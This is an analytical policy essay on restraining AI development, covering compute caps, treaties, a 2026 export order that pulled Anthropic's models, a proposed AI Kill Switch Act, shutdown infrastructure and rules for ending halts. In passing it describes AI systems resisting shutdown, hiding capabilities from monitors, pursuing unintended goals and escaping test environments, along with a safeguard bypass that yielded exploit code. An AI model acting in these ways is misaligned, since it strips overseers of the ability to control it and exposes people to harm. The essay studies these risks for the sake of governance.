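The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that safe development needs three abilities: making AI safer, measuring how dangerous it is, and holding back when necessary. Holding back reduces the danger permanently only if people use the time to improve at the other two.

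Companies would have reasons to use the compute for something else, such as new products or research they can apply as soon as the limit ends. Lifland and colleagues would address this by requiring each company to devote perhaps 25% of its compute to safety research and publish nearly all of the resulting code and findings. Outsiders could then see whether the work was real, and a company would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors could read it.

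Westover would also use the pause to defend the labs against foreign spies, develop better ways to assess risk and negotiate an international ban. Security is the easiest of these to judge, because testers can try to break in before and after the defenses are improved. Alignment is the hardest, and a long pause could end without anybody knowing whether it had worked. A government that imposes a pause should say at the start which results it expects and by when.

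### A proportionality check

Courts that review restrictions on people's rights often ask whether the restriction works and whether a milder one would do. For AI measures, two other useful questions are whether people can undo the measure and whether it creates a danger of its own. The table applies these four questions to loss of control.

| Measure | Is it effective? | Is a milder one enough? | Can people undo it? | What danger does it create? |
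|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Buys a few months | No, 14 days is too short to find many faults | Yes, at once | False reassurance |
| Cap of 15% on research compute | Buys about a year, if auditors can check it | Perhaps, if safety work needs only months | Yes, in steps | Loss of the US research lead |
| National pause | Only until rivals catch up | Perhaps, since a cap keeps more of the lead | Yes, though investors may not return | Loss of the lead, then a sudden jump |
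| International treaty | Yes, if the main powers comply | Yes, if a year or two of safety work is enough | Slowly, since withdrawal takes 12 months' notice | Control of research, and conflict over violations |
| Sabotage or military strikes | Uncertain, because rivals can hide their research | Usually, through talks or sanctions | No | War |

The best measure depends on the danger. Testing models before release, limiting who can use them and protecting their files better would suit the danger of biological weapons more closely than anything in the table, and would require giving up much less than slowing all AI research. If the danger is a seizure of power, a cap that allows more computing for customers may help to spread the benefits of AI, but a treaty that gathers the world's chips into monitored facilities could help whoever takes control of them.

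Whether milder measures would be enough to prevent loss of control depends on how long alignment work will take. A cap and a long waiting period might provide most of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, which would make the treaty excessive, but not the many years that Lifland expects. Audited records of how companies use their compute are useful in either case. Auditors need them to enforce the milder measures, and a government that later wanted a treaty would already know where much of the compute was and how it was being used.

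## Deciding who may declare, carry out and end an emergency

Audited records of compute help in an emergency only if someone has the legal power to act on them. Among US officials, the Secretary of Commerce has come closest to using such a power. In June 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

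### Ninety minutes to comply

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only selected partners doing defensive security work could use Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

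The order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that on 26 June he let certain trusted partners use Mythos, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

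The reason for the order came out gradually. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, several of them much weaker, could write the same exploit. It adds that government testers had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong even before the fix.

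If Anthropic is right, the order did very little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could have switched to another model that evening. But Anthropic was testing its own product in a dispute about it, and the government never published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that officials had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to.

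### A law written for something else

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision is about catastrophe, and the second is an odd basis for a rule that also cuts off everyone in Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

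It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the numbers that make up the model. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The department's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers, a risk Anthropic itself has warned about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument strained. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

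No court settled the question. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case when access returned. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the same legal theory remains available for the next order.

The government's review scheme for AI models is officially voluntary, but developers who stay out now face the threat of another order. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still had not published the scheme's rules by mid-October, so developers could not look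 up which models it covered.

Secrecy makes abuse hard to rule out. Before June, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether officials had treated the company differently from its competitors.

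The end of the order raises a similar doubt. When Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, it also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. These promises may be sensible, and some continued earlier work. But outsiders cannot tell whether they were a condition of ending the order, because nobody had published the conditions.

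The order also affected people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a think tank, argued that it hurt defenders who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did. Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

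Export law has a worse fault as a tool against loss of control. It governs who receives a technology, so the June order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos inside the company or training a more capable successor. An intelligence explosion would begin with that kind of internal work. The order led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not check nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. If it collects that information, the same order would stop much less next time.

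### Writing the power down

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Half of US adults went further after the summer's incidents, saying that AI development should be paused, according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

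Lawmakers have begun to answer. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, and members of both houses of Congress have proposed bills. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after any of four kinds of incident:

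- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

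Only the item about deaths and damage has a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the last item covers an AI office assistant that works on the wrong project for an afternoon. The bill requires a proportionate response, but that leaves most of the decision to the Secretary.

In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all began in tests. A company's lawyers could argue that none of them would count, and the government could answer that a test is no longer controlled once the agents are inside somebody else's servers. Congress should specify in the text whether such incidents count, since incidents during tests are the best early evidence of misalignment so far.

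The Secretary also has to find that an incident has already occurred. A model that only looked dangerous in an evaluation would not meet that condition. The discovery that led to the June order, in which people bypassed a model's safeguards, probably would not meet it either.

| | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding required | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
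| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the company must do | Get a licence before giving any foreigner access | Whatever is proportionate, up to a complete shutdown |
| How it can object | Apply for a licence or sue | Ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or petition a federal appeals court within 60 days |
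| What ends the order | The Secretary's decision, on unpublished grounds | The bill does not say |

Under the bill, an order stays in force while the company objects. If the Secretary does not answer a request to reconsider within five days, the request fails. These rules are reasonable in the first days of a real emergency, when a delay could be fatal, but become less reasonable with every week. The bill sets no deadline for the court. The Secretary must report to Congress, but Congress gets no vote on whether the order should continue.

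The missing exit condition is surprising because Lieu, who wrote the bill, was one of the two Democrats and two Republicans who asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria would end his order and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill comes a little closer to an answer. It would set up an AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That limit applies to the whole programme, so it would do little for a company under a mistaken order in the first year.

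### Finding the person who can stop it

A lawful order works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, and one company usually owns the plant, the controls and the switch. With AI, the equivalents may belong to different companies.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible switches at several levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control, which may not be the company that developed the model. Each level also has narrow and broad options: a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

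Narrow options are better when they work, because they disrupt fewer bystanders. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account. The hard part for officials is matching the incident to the right option. Feldgoise and colleagues want them to ask where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive remedy is, who controls that remedy, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. A government could answer the question about contacts long before an emergency by keeping an up-to-date phone list.

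The bluntest option is to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully today. It places this option last in a sequence of six responses. The table lists the main legal and organisational obstacles.

| Response | Who can carry it out | What may prevent it |
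|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm running the system | Nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | Records of the logins are incomplete |
| Shut down the model | Developer | The model runs on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
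| Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many private firms have to act, under legal powers that are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | The facility has backup power, or is outside the United States |

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. One is that officials may not know which building to disconnect, since the sites that can run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the large training centres. Another is that on-site backup power could keep a data centre running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. The failures also include uncertainty about which laws apply and which institution may act.

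The paper mainly considers a moderately dangerous system at a known address, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might simply ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in someone else's data centre. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The developer cannot switch it off, because the licence gave it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. If the firm and the data centre do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, and cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

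The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help in this example. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system. The mid-sized firm would fall below that threshold, and the data centre only rents out space. Ordering the developer to act would not help either, because it has nothing to switch off. Homeland Security could widen the definitions each year by rule, and this example is a good reason to include whoever controls the hardware. Colgan and colleagues complain more generally that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

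The court order is likely to be the slowest step, so a government could designate judges who are available at night and prepare the application in advance, leaving only the facts to fill in. The campaign group ControlAI, which argues for such powers in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, sees a similar risk of delay between companies. A developer that noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The group wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once, and also suggests an international switch.

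Licensed chips of the kind described in the previous section could replace many of those phone calls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024. A regulator could use them to stop a system without finding a cooperative operator. But a ministry could use the same power against an opposition newspaper, so the chips would need stronger legal safeguards against misuse than the phone list.

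### Thirty-five seconds

Stopping AI work is much easier when one company owns the model and the computers and makes the decision itself. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

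This figure is impressive, but it covers the easiest part of the process. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the problem with its agents' message board in July. If a company took that long to notice a problem, then an hour to decide and 35 seconds to stop, the last step would take less than 1/25,000 of the total time. Faster detection would save far more time than a faster switch, as would a rule that lets a junior employee on night duty give the order without waiting for an executive.

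OpenAI's September halt is useful evidence that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for more than a week and survive. It is much weaker evidence that companies can be left to decide when to stop, because no law gave anyone outside OpenAI a say in when the work resumed.

### How a halt could end

Treaties offer little guidance on ending a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets a condition under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Most focus on how a dissatisfied state may leave.

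Finke imagines an agreement among NATO members and China that caps the compute used for training, then considers seven conditions for raising or removing the cap and grades each on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real danger even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. It is verifiable if everyone can tell that it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind has a way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

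| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so ending requires everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
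| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Years without incidents from today's models would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe, as Finke acknowledges, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident. Requiring a global project that must include a particular country would let that country keep everyone else under the cap by staying out.

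Progress in safety is the only condition rated highly for accuracy, but somebody has to measure it. A council of experts could do so, though the choice of members might determine its finding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried and sceptical groups still disagreed widely after eight weeks of discussion.

A practical test avoids some of that problem. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments use a test like this to decide when to end a halt, they should let far more people try to break the system than seems necessary.

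Finke recommends postponing the conditions for relaxing the cap because nobody can yet write good ones. The cap would last five years, during which the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the states could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so the signatories would have time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

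The plan borrows from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised research before they had agreed on any cuts. Finke reverses the order: the restriction starts at once, and only the terms for lifting it are left for later. This is sensible when the danger could arrive before the research is done.

However, under the plan, the cap seems to expire after five years if states agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to race could therefore reject every draft and wait. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, which would prevent one state from blocking the conditions. It would be safer still to keep the cap for a further fixed period while talks continued.

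Finke accepts that a compute cap slows progress without stopping it. But if training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years developers could stay under the same cap and train models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. The cap would lose much of its effect before the new organisation had finished its work.

### Never ending, or ending too soon

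People who fear a permanent halt can point to past American emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than forty years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did both times Congress voted in 2019 to end his emergency on the Mexican border.

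An expiry date is weak protection if the person who declared the emergency can also renew it. It protects better if renewal requires a vote by someone else. Emergencies do sometimes end, but the Covid-19 emergency had lasted three years when President Biden signed a resolution ending it in 2023.

AI companies differ from most targets of emergency powers because their customers notice immediately when a model disappears, and investors lose money every day it is unavailable. The June order lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's halt lasted 11. When an order targets one rich company, the greater danger may be that officials give in to pressure before anyone understands the fault. A broad law or treaty is more likely to last too long, since it creates inspectors, licences and companies that benefit from keeping competitors out.

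The same arithmetic as before can help to choose what should happen when nobody acts. Suppose a halt costs 1 unit a year and a catastrophe costs 1,000. At the first yearly review, it is equally likely that the danger has passed or that it remains. Compare two rules:

- The halt continues unless officials end it. Once the danger has passed, they still fail to end it at 90% of reviews, so it lasts nine years too long on average and wastes 9 units.
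- The halt ends unless the legislature renews it. When the danger remains, there is a 20% chance that the legislature wrongly lets the halt lapse.

If each rule leads only to the mistake described, the two have the same expected loss when restarting too soon would add 4.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That increase amounts to a loss of 45 units, and a 20% chance of it is an expected loss of 9, the same as under the other rule. Someone who puts the entire risk from AI at 1% should therefore prefer a halt that lapses by default, while someone who thinks an early restart would add 10 percentage points should prefer one that continues.

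Better reviews greatly strengthen the case for continuing a halt by default. If officials failed to end an unnecessary halt at only half of the reviews, it would last one extra year, and continuing by default would be the better rule whenever an early restart added more than half a point. People who want a long halt therefore have a strong reason to support independent reviewers, even though those reviewers might end it.

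Officials could end a halt in stages, first replacing it with a milder limit and then lifting that in steps. Ending too soon would then be easier to correct, and people who feared a permanent halt would see some of the restrictions go early. Different measures also need different time limits. A single official might be allowed to stop a system for 30 days, after which the legislature would have to approve any extension. A treaty that takes years to negotiate needs a much longer first term.

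### A checklist for any emergency power

Someone judging a proposed power over AI can ask these questions of the text:

1. **What must officials find before they act?** Look for an event or measurement that an outsider could recognise. "National security" alone would allow almost anything.
2. **Does the finding cover tests and unreleased models?** Most of the evidence of misalignment in 2026 came from them.
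3. **Who declares the emergency, and who else must agree?** One official may need to act alone for a few days, but should not be able to do so for a year.
4. **Would the same rule apply to every company with a similar model?** If not, officials can use it to punish a critic or help a favourite.
5. **Does it reach the danger?** Export law can restrict foreign customers while training continues at home.
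6. **Can the person who receives the order carry it out?** The developer, the firm running the system and the owner of the building may be three different companies.
7. **Has anyone rehearsed it?** A drill should time detection and decision as well as the switch itself.
8. **Does it stop a system without handing it over?** Officials who can take control of the most capable models could use them to seize power.
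9. **How soon will a court or legislature see the evidence?** Secret evidence may be necessary, but somebody independent has to read it.
10. **What ends the order, and who decides that?** The conditions should be public before the order begins, so that nobody can bargain over them in private.
11. **What happens if nobody does anything?** Find out whether the measure lapses or continues, because people who prefer that outcome need only wait.
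12. **What replaces it?** A milder restriction gives officials a chance to correct a mistake before all the protection is gone.
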